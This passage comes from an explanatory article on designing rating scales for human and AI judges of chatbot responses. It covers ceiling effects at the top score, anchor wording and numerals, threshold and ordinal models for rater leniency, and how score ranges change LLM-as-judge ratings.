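These labels also do badly when most responses are poor. If the original shares were reversed, with 40% "very bad", 40% "bad", 10% in the middle and 5% on each favourable label, the balanced scale would still have a limit of 0.933. With the new labels, 80% of responses would be rated "bad", and the limit would fall to about 0.70.

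An experiment in an appendix by Garg and Johari shows that this is a practical risk. About 500 people rated short texts, and the scale with mostly favourable labels was the worst at separating the texts by quality. The labels that worked for freelancers may have been a poor fit for the texts. A developer should therefore rate a small sample first and add labels in the part of the quality range where the responses fall. The labels may need changing again when the model improves.

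### Changing only the numerals

Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, changed the numerals on a scale but kept the words the same. In July 1988, interviewers showed 1,032 West German adults a picture of a ladder with 11 rungs and asked how successful they had been in life. The bottom rung meant "not at all successful" and the top "extremely successful". The rungs were numbered from 0 to 10 for 480 people, chosen at random, and from −5 to +5 for the other 552.

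On a ladder numbered 0 to 10, 34% of people placed themselves in the lower half, from 0 to 5. When the same 11 rungs were numbered −5 to +5, only 13% chose the lower half, from −5 to 0. With both scales converted to 0 to 10, the mean was 6.4 for the first group and 7.3 for the second.

The share of people on the top rung was almost the same on the two ladders, at 3% and 4%. The negative numerals moved people out of the lower half and into the region just below the top. On the ladder from −5 to +5, 58% of answers were +2 or +3, compared with 40% on the equivalent rungs of the other ladder, 7 and 8. Changing the numerals can therefore move more answers into the upper part of a scale without producing more top scores.

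Schwarz and colleagues considered two explanations. People may dislike giving themselves a negative number, or the numbers may change what the words mean. "Not at all successful" suggests an absence of success next to a 0 but outright failure next to a −5. If so, someone who has had neither great successes nor great failures would choose a point near the bottom of the scale that starts at 0 but near the middle of the scale that starts at −5.

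The researchers gave an anonymous questionnaire to 101 students. Half rated their own success and childhood happiness, and half rated their parents'. Ratings of the students' own success averaged 5.96 on the scale from 0 to 10 and 7.38 on the scale from −5 to +5, after conversion to the same units. Ratings of their parents' success also rose, from 7.04 to 8.13. If vanity were the main cause, the effect should have been weaker for parents, and it was not. The bottom of the scale was labelled "unsuccessful" for some students and "not so successful" for others, but this made no difference to the effect of the numerals.

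In the last experiment, 22 students read about other people's ratings instead of giving their own. One person had supposedly rated his satisfaction with his health one rung above the bottom. Students who saw this as a 1 on a scale from 0 to 10 guessed that he had visited a doctor 1.0 times in the past month, while those who saw it as −4 guessed 2.2 times. With only about 11 students per group, the size of the difference is uncertain. But the result supports the idea that numerals change what a rating means, since the students had no reason to protect a stranger's image. It also suggests that a developer reading a table of scores could be misled in the same way as the raters.

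Schwarz and colleagues recommend numbering a scale from zero upwards when it measures the amount of one quality, and from negative to positive when it runs between two opposites. By that rule, −3 to +3 suits a comparison that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and 0 to 6 suits a rating of helpfulness. The scale in the 2023 experiment mixed the two types by using 1 for both useless responses, which have no value, and damaging ones, which have negative value. A rater who thought mainly of damage might well have given a harmless but useless answer a 2 or a 3.

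These experiments concerned people's lives, where "success" has no agreed meaning, and the effect may be smaller for responses that raters can check. AI raters need separate tests, including tests with the labels in reverse order.

### Labels on every point or only at the ends

The scale in the 2023 experiment had descriptions only for 1 and 7, so two raters could agree on what a perfect response was and still disagree about whether a response with one wrong detail deserved a 4 or a 6.

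Schwarz and colleagues cite earlier research that found scales more reliable when every point had a verbal label. *Should I Label All Scale Points or Just the End Points*, an article for survey researchers, gives arguments for and against verbal labels. People express opinions more naturally in words, but the usual labels are ambiguous, so respondents may differ on what it means to "somewhat favor" a policy. Numerals are more abstract, but they suggest that the points are equally far apart.

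Equal spacing matters to anyone who averages the scores. If "good" is 5, "very good" is 6 and "perfect" is 7, the two steps count equally in the average, though raters may see the step from "very good" to "perfect" as much larger. Garg and Johari treat the numbers for the labels as a separate choice, which the designer can make after seeing how people use the words. A developer could, for example, count "perfect" as 8 instead of 7 if the difference in quality justified it. This changes averages, but it can't separate two responses with the same label.

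Describing what a user could do with the response avoids some of the ambiguity of adjectives. On a five-point scale, a 5 could mean "usable as it stands", a 4 "usable after a small correction", a 3 "usable after substantial editing", a 2 "quicker to start again" and a 1 "harmful if anyone relied on it". A rater can check these descriptions more easily than they can tell "good" from "very good". A strong model would earn a 5 fairly easily, so a developer comparing strong models would need another point above it.

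Full labels also take longer to read, and raters may forget them. The buttons in the 2023 rating form showed only numbers, so the simplest improvement would have been to print the definitions next to the buttons.

### Example responses

A developer can show raters an example response for a point on the scale instead of describing the point. Bansal and colleagues did part of this in their prompt, which included the lakehouse answer and a response about which foods are safe for someone with a nut allergy. The second response called eggs, apples and carrots unsafe, and added pad thai, which was not on the list. The imagined rater put it in the "lower rung" because it had wrong answers, repeated itself and gave no explanations.

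The two examples had no numerical scores, so raters could not use them to learn where a 6 ended and a 7 began. They were also so far apart in quality that almost any rater would, without help, put an answer that bans carrots below a reasonable definition of a lakehouse. Raters' cut-offs would be more consistent if the two examples came from either side of a difficult boundary, such as a strong 6 and a weak 7, with the reason for the difference explained.

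An example can also override the definition beside it. The lakehouse answer calls a stream a large body of water but still belongs in the "higher rung", so a rater who notices the error may conclude that small errors don't count. The example then becomes a reference answer, and the top score effectively means "about as good as this example". This might make raters more lenient than the words "cannot think of a way to make it better" would on their own, but the 2023 experiment did not test it.

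Each kind of task also needs its own examples, because raters find it hard to judge whether a piece of computer code is as good as a definition of a lakehouse. Raters may copy the wrong feature of an example, such as its length, and reward answers of about 64 words. Examples also age, so one from a 2023 model that deserved a 7 at the time may look like a 5 beside a later model's output. The developer can then replace it, which makes old and new scores hard to compare, or keep it, which makes the top score too easy to earn.

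### The cost of a stricter top score

When too many responses get a 7, a stricter definition of 7 helps only if it divides the responses that used to get that score. If nearly all of them fail the new standard, they move to 6 and join the responses already there.

Suppose 60% of responses get a 7, 20% get a 6 and each of the other five points gets 4%. A stricter definition raises *t*₆ and leaves the other cut-offs alone, so the 7s and 6s together still make up 80%. The formula for unevenly used points gives these limits on the correlation between score and quality:

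| Definition of a 7 | Responses given a 7 | Responses given a 6 | Limit on the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 20% | 0.881 |
| Somewhat stricter | 40% | 40% | 0.934 |
| Much stricter | 10% | 70% | 0.810 |
| Nearly impossible | 0% | 80% | 0.698 |

The somewhat stricter definition is a clear improvement. With the much stricter one, the scores would separate the responses less well than before, even though the share of 7s falls from 60% to 10%, so counting 7s alone would be misleading. If the definition were so strict that no one gave a 7, the scale would have one fewer usable point and no benefit in return. The German ladder had this problem to some extent. Hardly anyone chose "extremely successful", and on the version from −5 to +5, more than a third of people chose the rung two below it.

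A developer who wants a very strict 7 therefore also has to redefine the 6 and the 5 to cover the responses that no longer qualify for the top score. For example, a 7 could require that an expert found nothing to correct or add, a 6 could allow one omission that most users would not notice, and a 5 could allow one error that a user would notice but could easily fix. Raters would need enough knowledge to tell these apart. Without it, they would choose among the three scores partly by guessing, which would make the distribution look better but add little information about the responses.

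## Detecting and correcting a ceiling in human scores

A stricter definition of the top score helps only if the old definition caused the pile of 7s. Scores may also pile up at 7 because the responses are good, some raters are lenient, raters are hurrying, or nobody showed them a better response. A developer can't tell these causes apart using the scores alone, but can check for each one.

### Finding the cause

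| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses | Experts re-rate a sample, without seeing the first scores | Experts find little to correct in the 7s |
| Easy top anchor | Plant flawed responses and ask raters to mark any errors | Raters mark the errors but still give a 7 |
| Leniency | Give the same responses to several raters | Some raters give far more 7s than others |
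| Low effort | Plant obvious flaws and repeat some responses | Raters miss the flaws, or change their scores widely |
| No second response | Show some raters a better response alongside | The share of 7s falls |

The developer plants a flaw by copying a response that received 7s, changing one fact in it and mixing the copy in with the other responses. A rater who gives the copy a 7 either missed the error or thought that a 7 allowed it, so raters also need to mark the errors they see to show which happened. It helps to plant flaws of different sizes, because any reader will notice a response that answers the wrong question, but only someone who knows the subject will notice a wrong date.

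A developer can also have people make small improvements to responses rated 7, then ask new judges to compare the two versions. If the judges regularly prefer the edited versions, the originals had room for improvement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), workers made small edits that improved summaries of Reddit posts, and a separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. Those summaries had not been chosen for their high ratings, but the same method would work on responses that were.

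When several raters score the same responses, a developer can separate the raters' habits from the quality of the responses. The developer can also compare shares of 7s among raters who saw different responses, as long as the responses were assigned at random. Suppose each rater gave 300 ratings and 60% of all ratings were 7s. If raters differed only by chance, about 95% of them would have a share between 54% and 66%. A rater who gave 7s 90% of the time would almost certainly be using an easier standard or not reading the responses.

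On questions of opinion, though, a high average may reflect what the rater believes. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. Many chose moral or political subjects, and some who happened to ask the same question, such as "Does God exist?", still preferred different replies. Treating all such differences as leniency would remove real disagreement from the data.

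Developers can catch raters who click at random by repeating responses, because those raters' scores change between viewings. A rater who clicks 7 every time is perfectly consistent, so developers also need to include responses with planted flaws. Small changes are normal even in careful raters. *Describing Subjective Experiment Consistency by p-Value P-P Plot* (2020) treats a score as a random draw, because a person who sees the same item repeatedly may alternate between "Good" and "Fair". A change from 7 to 6 therefore means little, while a change from 7 to 2 suggests that the rater wasn't paying attention at least once.

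Experts can check most directly whether the responses are good, but they disagree too. When Stiennon and his co-authors compared pairs of summaries, they agreed with one another only 73% of the time, while their workers agreed with them 77% of the time. The researchers' agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Experts who re-rate a sample of 7s should therefore discuss their disagreements before the developer treats their scores as a standard.

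### Rating without a second response

A rater who sees only one response may give it a 7 because nothing on the screen shows how it could be better. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from NVIDIA, had people rate two responses to the same prompt one after the other. Early analysis suggested that this gave better-calibrated scores, in that a much better response was more likely to get a much higher score.

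Bansal and colleagues also showed raters two responses at once and asked them to score each from 1 to 7. On 500 pairs, the order implied by these scores disagreed with the order implied by rating responses one at a time in 58% of cases, counting a tie against a win as a disagreement. Seeing a second response evidently changes how people score, though some of the disagreement must come from ordinary inconsistency. The result doesn't show that people gave fewer 7s when they saw two responses. To test that, a developer would have to assign raters at random to see one response or two and compare the share of 7s in each group.

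Even raters who see both responses may give them the same score while preferring one. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. This figure probably overstates how often equally scored responses really differed, because the form made raters choose a side unless both responses were unusable. If three raters saw no difference and picked one of the two "slightly better" options at random, all three would pick the same side 25% of the time. With four or five raters, the chance would be higher because the dataset's makers kept only the three most similar answers.

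### The threshold model

In the cut-off model from the first section, often called a threshold model, each score covers an interval of the rater's impression *u*, which is high for good responses. An easy anchor lowers the top cut-off, *t*₆, for all raters, while leniency lowers one rater's cut-offs. When a rater makes little effort, the score depends little on the response.

Suppose that raters' impressions of one system's responses follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and a standard deviation of 1. The share of responses that reach a cut-off *t* is then Φ(*μ* − *t*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A response's score is 1 plus the number of cut-offs it reaches, so the system's mean score is

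1 + Φ(*μ* − *t*₁) + Φ(*μ* − *t*₂) + … + Φ(*μ* − *t*₆)

Suppose system A has a mean quality of 1.0, system B has a mean of 1.5, and the cut-offs are −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The shares of A's responses that reach these cut-offs are 99.9%, 99.4%, 97.7%, 93.3%, 84.1% and 69.1%. They add up to 5.44, so A's mean score is 6.44. The same calculation gives B a mean score of 6.74.

| Cut-offs | Mean score, A | Mean score, B | Difference | Share of 7s, A | Share of 7s, B |
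|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.44 | 6.74 | 0.31 | 69% | 84% |
| All six raised by 1.5 | 4.43 | 5.25 | 0.82 | 16% | 31% |
| Only *t*₆ raised by 1.5 | 5.90 | 6.21 | 0.31 | 16% | 31% |

The difference in quality between the two systems is the same in every row, but with low cut-offs the difference in their scores shrinks from 0.82 to 0.31 points, and a developer might conclude that B is hardly better. Further progress would look even smaller. A third system with a mean quality of 2.0 would score 6.90 with the original cut-offs, just 0.16 above B.

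Raising only *t*₆ reduces the number of 7s as much as raising all the cut-offs does, but the difference in mean scores stays at 0.31 because most of the former 7s become 6s.

However, the loss of information is smaller than the loss of points suggests. Scores crowded near the top also vary less, which makes a small difference easier to detect. The typical standard deviation of the two systems' scores is 0.86 with the original cut-offs and 1.70 with all six raised, so the difference between A and B is 0.36 standard deviations with the ceiling and 0.48 without it. A developer would need about 124 ratings of each system with the ceiling, and about 68 without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting more ratings can therefore help compare two systems despite a ceiling, but it doesn't separate individual responses that all get a 7.

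### Measuring the ceiling

The simplest measure of a ceiling is the share of ratings at the top score. A developer should calculate it overall, for each rater, and for each kind of task, because scores may hit a ceiling on easy questions but not on hard ones.

The share of 7s says nothing about how raters use the other points. A second measure, the effective number of points, does. If *p*ₖ is the share of scores at point *k*, the entropy of the distribution is

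*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*₇ ln *p*₇)

and the effective number of points is *e* to the power *H*. It is 7 if raters use all seven points equally and 1 if they use only one. For system A it is 2.7 with the original cut-offs and 6.6 after all six go up. For system B it is 1.8 and 5.6.

Entropy ignores the order of the points, so a dataset split evenly between 6s and 7s has the same effective number, 2, as one split evenly between 1s and 7s. The second dataset has a much higher variance. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), which analysed how people and language models judge the likelihood of events, favours entropy because variance is very high when answers gather at the two extremes, even though they form just two tight groups. It makes sense to report both measures.

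Neither measure shows whether the scores are good. A rater who clicks at random will have an effective number close to 7. Pooling raters can also mislead. If half of them give only 5s and the other half only 7s, the whole dataset has an effective number of 2, even though each rater uses only one point.

A common rule is that a ceiling effect exists when more than 15% of answers have the highest possible score. The rule comes from research on health questionnaires, where Terwee and colleagues included it in a 2007 list of quality criteria, following McHorney and Tarlov's work in 1995. In that research, it applies to a patient's total score over many questions, which can take dozens of values, so 15% at the maximum is a lot.

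The rule doesn't transfer well to a single rating. Raters who used a five-point scale evenly would put 20% of responses at the top and fail it. System A uses the scale almost evenly after all six cut-offs go up, but it also fails narrowly, with 16% of responses at 7. GPT-3.5-Turbo passed easily in the 2023 experiment, with under 5% of its scores at the top, although roughly three quarters of its scores fell on two points. A developer who wants a warning level for a seven-point scale could instead examine the ratings more closely when the effective number of points falls below about 4, though that threshold is a judgement and isn't based on a study.

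Language models' ratings of their own answers provide some evidence that crowded scores are less useful. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asked models to rate their answers out of 10 on several measures, including confidence and effort, and then checked which answers were correct. Models gave the maximum confidence score 37.3% of the time, but gave the equivalent effort score, 1 out of 10, only 6.0% of the time. Confidence scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones better on tasks where the scores varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.32.

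The paper says this confirms that a ceiling directly impairs the scores. This conclusion is too strong, because a task that mixes very easy and very hard questions would produce both more varied scores and clearer separation. The correlation is also fairly weak, and human raters may behave differently.

### Scores in other datasets

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of *HelpSteer2*, contains about 37,000 responses that people rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The average was 2.79 for helpfulness and 3.30 for coherence (how clear and consistent a response is). The volunteers who built Open Assistant, another public dataset, gave responses an average of 2.57 for quality on the same range. These averages are all below 4, but many of the individual scores could still be 4s.

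In *HelpSteer2*, where most responses came from stronger models, the average coherence score rose to 3.64, with a standard deviation of 0.65. These two numbers are enough to estimate the share of 4s. The average score was 0.36 points below 4, and the average squared shortfall was 0.65² + 0.36², or about 0.55. If every lower score was a 3 or a 2, these figures imply that 73% of the scores were 4s. If every lower score was a 3 or a 0, they imply 69%. Other combinations fall in between. The same calculation gives 39% to 49% for the first dataset, so the share of 4s grew considerably.

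*HelpSteer2* concludes that coherence is no longer a challenge for strong models. The helpfulness ratings support this to some extent. The same people gave the same responses an average of only 2.87 for helpfulness, and those scores varied more than in the first dataset (a standard deviation of 1.27, up from 0.98). Generally lenient or careless raters would have given high scores for helpfulness too. But the anchor for a 4 in coherence may also be easier to satisfy, and the ratings can't rule that out.

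The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 in the first dataset to 0.50 in the second. We'd expect this if most responses are coherent and differ mainly in other ways. The coherence question now gives developers less information for the same cost, and a harder question might be worth asking instead.

Stiennon and his co-authors report how often summaries got the top score. Their workers rated summaries from 1 to 7, where a 7 meant "an excellent representation of the post", and the instructions told them to score high if it was hard to find improvements. Summaries from a model trained on human comparisons got a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate human summaries and 23% for the human summaries.

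According to Stiennon and colleagues, the workers had a high bar for a perfect score. The threshold model can be used to check whether the 7s had a consistent meaning. If 45% of one group reaches a cut-off and 23% of another does, their means are 0.61 standard deviations apart, assuming both follow bell curves with the same spread. A random summary from the first group should then beat a random one from the second 67% of the time. In direct comparisons, workers preferred the trained model's summaries to the human ones about 70% of the time.

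The match is close, though some of it may be luck, since the calculation treats two summaries of the same post as unrelated. The match suggests that the 7s still carried useful information about the systems, even at 45%. Unlike most raters on crowdsourcing sites, these workers had training, regular feedback and a chat room where they could ask the researchers questions.

PRISM used a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The computer recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that people wouldn't fix on particular numbers. Even so, the scores had spikes at 1, 50 and 100. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, so if two models tied at 100, the computer chose between them at random.

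PRISM's survey shows how much the clustering of high scores can depend on the question. Before talking to the models, participants used a similar slider to say how far they agreed that various qualities were important. Qualities such as factuality and fluency averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. When asked whether a model should reflect their own values, the same people gave an average of 54, with a standard deviation of 26. The slider and the people were the same for both sets of scores, so neither can fully explain the high scores for factuality. Most participants probably do think factuality is very important.

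Recent data from AI raters also show a ceiling. *ConVAWG* (2026), which presents a method for generating artificial dialogues about violence against women and girls, used four AI raters to compare nine systems on scales from 1 to 5. Of 171,155 ratings, 57.5% were 5s and 89.3% were 4s or 5s. For the ConVAWG system, 75.1% were 5s. By the formula for unevenly used points, the correlation between score and quality across the whole set can't exceed 0.88.

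The scores still separated some systems. For how human the dialogues seemed, ConVAWG got a 5 on 50.7% of its dialogues, compared with 41.4% for GPT-5.2 prompted directly and 27.1% for DeepSeek-V4. The paper reports the full distribution for every system because averages so close to 5 make strong systems look more alike than they are. Anyone who publishes preference data could do the same with little extra work, so that readers don't have to estimate the share of top scores from a mean and standard deviation.

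### Testing new anchors in a pilot

If the checks point to an easy anchor, the developer should try new wording on a small sample before collecting more data. The developer can randomly split raters into two groups, one using the old anchors and one the new, and have both rate the same responses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of 7s from 60% to 40%, each group needs about 97 independent ratings. Repeated ratings by the same few people are not fully independent, so a real pilot should be somewhat larger.

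A fall in 7s shows only that the new anchor is stricter. To find out whether it improves the ratings, the developer can include pairs in which one response is known to be better, such as an original and a copy with a planted error. The developer can then calculate how often the better response gets the higher score, minus how often the worse one does. Raters who guess between 5, 6 and 7 will increase both rates by about the same amount, so guessing won't raise the difference much.

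Stiennon and colleagues followed a similar procedure for their seven-point ratings but did not compare two versions of the scale. They rated a small set of summaries themselves to find points of confusion, wrote the instructions, and had a few workers try the task before bringing in a larger group. The final instructions included answers to those first workers' questions.

One of the questions concerned the score of 6 for accuracy. A 7 meant that a summary had no incorrect or misleading statements. A summary that included anything absent from the post, "no matter how small", could get at most a 5. This left no clear meaning for a 6, and the instructions referred confused workers to the list of answers. Raters may avoid an unclear score like this or interpret it in different ways, and a pilot is an inexpensive way to find it first.

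Sometimes a different kind of question works better than a new anchor. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2024) says that ratings from 1 to 5 often skew high because nothing ties them to specific features of the text. Its alternative is to check a summary sentence by sentence and fact by fact, then report percentages, such as the share of key facts that the summary covers. Earlier research found that these percentages matched human feedback better. This works for summaries because the original text provides a list of facts to check, but there is no such list for a poem or a piece of advice.

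Raters' standards may shift again after the pilot. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between human summaries and those of one early model in most batches of work. A change in how often workers preferred the human summaries would probably have meant that their standards had shifted, but the preference stayed roughly constant. A developer could similarly include the same 50 responses in every batch and check whether their average score rises.

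New anchors can't repair scores that people have already given. For those, a developer has to rely on statistics.

### Standardising each rater's scores

The usual correction for leniency is to standardise each rater's scores separately, as the makers of *CogManip* did:

*z* = (score − the rater's mean) / the rater's standard deviation

Suppose a strict rater gives three responses 3, 4 and 5, and a lenient rater gives the same responses 5, 6 and 7. Subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation turns both sets of scores into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, which removes the difference in leniency.

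The formula fails for a rater who always gives a 7. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 0, so every *z* is 0 divided by 0. Some programs report a missing value, which removes the rater from the data. Others put in a 0, which treats each response as average. The rater may have thought all the responses were excellent or may not have read any of them, and the formula can't distinguish the two cases.

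A rater who almost always gives a 7 causes a different problem. If someone gives 99 responses a 7 and one response a 6, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and the 6 is almost 10 standard deviations below that rater's mean. In an average with other raters, this one mild criticism would outweigh all their scores for that response. A developer can limit the damage by capping extreme values, or by subtracting each rater's mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

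Standardising also assumes that raters saw responses of similar quality. This is reasonable when the developer assigns responses at random and each rater scores many of them. In PRISM, people wrote their own prompts, and after the first turn they saw only replies from the model they had rated highest. Someone who asked easy questions may have had a high average because the responses were better, and standardising removes that difference along with any leniency.

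*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* keeps raw scores. Its raters estimated how likely an event was, so a person who often answered 90 might have thought the events were more likely than someone who often answered 60 did. The raters had also received guidance on using the scale and had to pass attention checks. The same argument applies to an anchor with a concrete meaning. If a 7 means "an expert found no errors", two experts who give different numbers of 7s disagree about errors, and the developer should look at the responses before adjusting the scores.

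The correction also can't separate two responses that a rater scored the same, because it only shifts and stretches each rater's scores. If a rater gave many responses a 7, they will all still have the same score after the correction, even if that score is no longer 7.

Evidence is mixed on whether dropping raters with suspicious scores helps. *HelpSteer2* discarded about half of its annotations, partly because of low agreement, and the remaining scores agreed much better. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out workers with poor agreement did not help their reward model, and most other attempts at filtering made it worse. They had already trained their workers carefully, so perhaps fewer of them deserved removal. Missing planted flaws is a better reason to drop a rater than an unusual average score, because planted flaws show whether the rater read the responses.

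### Models with a cut-off for each rater

An ordinal model treats scores as ordered categories, so it doesn't assume that the step from 5 to 6 is the same size as the step from 6 to 7. In the version with rater-specific cut-offs, response *i* has a quality *q*ᵢ, rater *j* has six cut-offs of their own, and

probability that rater *j* gives response *i* a 7 = Φ(*q*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ₆)

Similar formulas cover the other scores. A computer then searches for the qualities and cut-offs that make the observed scores most likely. The raters must have scored some of the same responses, or at least random samples from the same source. Otherwise, a lenient rater is indistinguishable from one who saw good responses.

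The model's advantage is that it allows a 7 to mean different things from different raters. Suppose system A's responses have a mean quality of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and ignore random error in the raters' impressions. If a lenient rater's cut-off for a 7 is 0.5, the responses that rater scores 7 have an average quality of 1.5. If a strict rater's cut-off is 2, the average is 2.5. In the model, the strict rater's 7 therefore raises the estimate of quality more than the lenient rater's does, while a simple average counts both the same.

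Stiennon and colleagues used a simpler version of this idea for comparisons. Their workers recorded how confident they were that one summary was better. For each worker, the researchers found the confidence level above which that person's choices should agree with the researchers' choices 80% of the time, and they used only choices above that level to select among reward models. The researchers had to judge many of the same pairs themselves, but the method didn't rely on a bell curve.

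Estimating separate cut-offs for each rater takes a lot of data. With 13 raters and six cut-offs each, there are 78 to estimate, and a rater who never gives a 1 or a 2 provides little evidence about where their lowest cut-offs are. A common simplification uses one set of cut-offs for everybody and moves the whole set up or down for each rater. This requires only 18 numbers, six for the cut-offs and 12 for the shifts relative to the first rater. It assumes that a lenient rater is equally lenient at every point on the scale, which won't be true of someone who gives 7s freely but scores bad responses as harshly as anybody.

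*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) rejected a model of this kind for similar reasons. The experiment tested whether telling people different things about an AI system beforehand changed their answers on a graded scale. The researchers thought this might affect the ends of the scale differently from the middle, and they had only 46 participants in each group. They instead averaged each person's answers and used a simpler test, accepting that they would lose some information. That is probably the right choice for a small dataset.

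The ordinal model also fails when a rater always gives a 7. The lower the model sets that rater's cut-offs, the better it fits the scores, so the estimates keep falling towards minus infinity. Assuming in advance that raters don't differ too widely can keep the estimates finite, but they then depend heavily on that assumption, and the rater's scores still provide no information about which responses are better.

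The same problem affects responses. Suppose that four raters score two responses and give both of them a 7 every time. For either response, the probability of its scores is

Φ(*q* − *t*₁₆) × Φ(*q* − *t*₂₆) × Φ(*q* − *t*₃₆) × Φ(*q* − *t*₄₆)

The same raters gave both responses the same scores, so the formula is identical for both, and the scores provide the same evidence about the quality of each. If a model placed the first response above the second, swapping the two would fit the scores just as well. This is true for any choice of cut-offs or bell curve. A program that uses other information about the responses, such as their length, may rank them, but the ranking then comes from that information and not from the ratings.

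A threshold model can still compare whole systems when many responses get a 7. In the constructed example, 69% of A's responses and 84% of B's reach the cut-off for a 7, which puts the systems' underlying means 0.5 and 1.0 standard deviations above it. The difference of 0.5 standard deviations equals the true gap, even though the mean scores differ by only 0.31 points on the seven-point scale.

But this depends on the two systems having equally varied responses. A system with A's mean of 1.0 but a standard deviation of 0.5 would also get a 7 on 84% of its responses, even though it would be only more consistent than A, not better on average. The lower scores can distinguish this system from B, since 98% of its responses would get at least a 6, compared with 93% of B's. A developer could detect that gap with a few hundred ratings, but it would be hard to see with 50.

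To rank the all-7 responses, someone has to judge them again. The developer can ask raters to compare them in pairs, have experts look for faults, or collect new ratings with the stricter anchors from the pilot. Only the tied responses need new judgments, so this costs less than rating the whole dataset again.

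## How the score range changes what AI raters report

A developer can use an AI rater to judge tied responses again cheaply, and can change its score range by editing a few words of the prompt. For some tasks, changing the range roughly rescales the scores, so a response that got a 4 on a range of 0 to 5 would get about an 8 on 0 to 10 and about an 80 on 0 to 100. This is much less true for judging open-ended answers, the task closest to preference data.

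### The same items on three ranges

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six language models from 2024 and 2025 rate 5,497 items on ranges of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-7B. The items came from six public test sets, and the models rated the similarity of two sentences (STS-B), the toxicity of a text (ToxiGen), the ethics of a decision (MoralChoice), the truthfulness of an answer (TruthfulQA), the quality of a news summary (SummEval) and the quality of a chatbot's answers to open-ended questions (MT-Bench).

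The researchers measured each model's consistency by converting all its scores to a range of 0 to 1 and calculating the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls when they differ in level or order. The six models' average consistency across the three ranges was 0.958 for MoralChoice and 0.949 for ToxiGen, but only 0.740 for MT-Bench. For summaries, it was 0.794 between the 0–5 and 0–10 ranges, and 0.770 between 0–5 and 0–100.

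Consistency also differed widely between models, with Llama at 0.868 and Mistral at 0.479 on MT-Bench. A developer with Mistral ratings on both 0–5 and 0–10 scales therefore can't just double the 0–5 ratings and combine the two sets.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the range. The models ran at a temperature of 1, which leaves some randomness in their output, so a model might give the same response a 3 once and a 4 another time, even with the same prompt. Li and colleagues did not have the models rate the items twice on the same range, so we don't know how consistent their ratings would have been without a change in range. Belz and Kow found that people are not very consistent either when they score the same forecasts twice.

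### Is 0–5 the best range?

The same study compared the models with people. Twelve graduate students rated 150 items, 25 from each test set, on all three ranges. They used the ranges in random order, with about a week or more between sessions. For each item, the researchers compared the average of the 12 human scores with the average of the six AI scores.

| Items | Agreement on 0–5 | Agreement on 0–10 | Agreement on 0–100 |
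|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (ethics) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Li and colleagues conclude that human and AI raters agree most on a 0–5 scale and least on a 0–10 scale, though they note that the best range can depend on the task. Agreement was highest with 0–5 on four of the six test sets and lowest with 0–10 on five. But on MT-Bench, the set most like ordinary preference data, agreement was highest with 0–10.

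The average gap between human and AI scores was only slightly smaller on the 0–5 scale (11.1% of the range) than on the 0–10 scale (12.2%). That difference of 1.1 percentage points is about a twentieth of a point on the 0–5 scale.

The paper and its appendices give no confidence intervals. For 150 items, a standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.80 to 0.89 for the agreement of 0.853 and 0.74 to 0.85 for 0.805. The overlap is a reason for caution, though it doesn't prove that the difference is due to chance, because the same items and raters produced both figures. MT-Bench has only 25 items, and its interval on the 0–10 scale is about 0.24 to 0.78, so the reversal there could easily be due to chance too.

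To check whether randomness in the models' output affected the result, the researchers had Llama and Gemini rate the 150 items at four temperatures. The 0–5 range came first or tied for first in six of the eight comparisons, which somewhat supports their conclusion. However, Gemini's agreement with people on the 0–100 range varied from 0.704 to 0.784 depending on the temperature. That difference is larger than the 0.048 between the best and worst ranges in the main result, though one model's scores naturally vary more than an average of six models.

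It's also odd that 0–10 did worse than both 0–5 and 0–100. If a wider range made rating harder, 0–100 should have done worst. The human scores may explain this. The reliability of the six men's average score fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while the six women's barely changed (0.933 and 0.932) and the AI panel's rose slightly (0.944 to 0.950). The AI panel's agreement with the men also fell much more than its agreement with the women. One or two men who used the 0–10 range unusually could have caused much of the dip, in which case the dip would be weak evidence about AI raters. An experiment could avoid this problem by changing the range only for the models and comparing them with one fixed set of human scores.

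### Range or granularity?

Li and colleagues allowed fractional scores on every range, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5. In principle, the study varied the range but not the granularity, so it can't show whether a five-point scale is better than a ten-point one.

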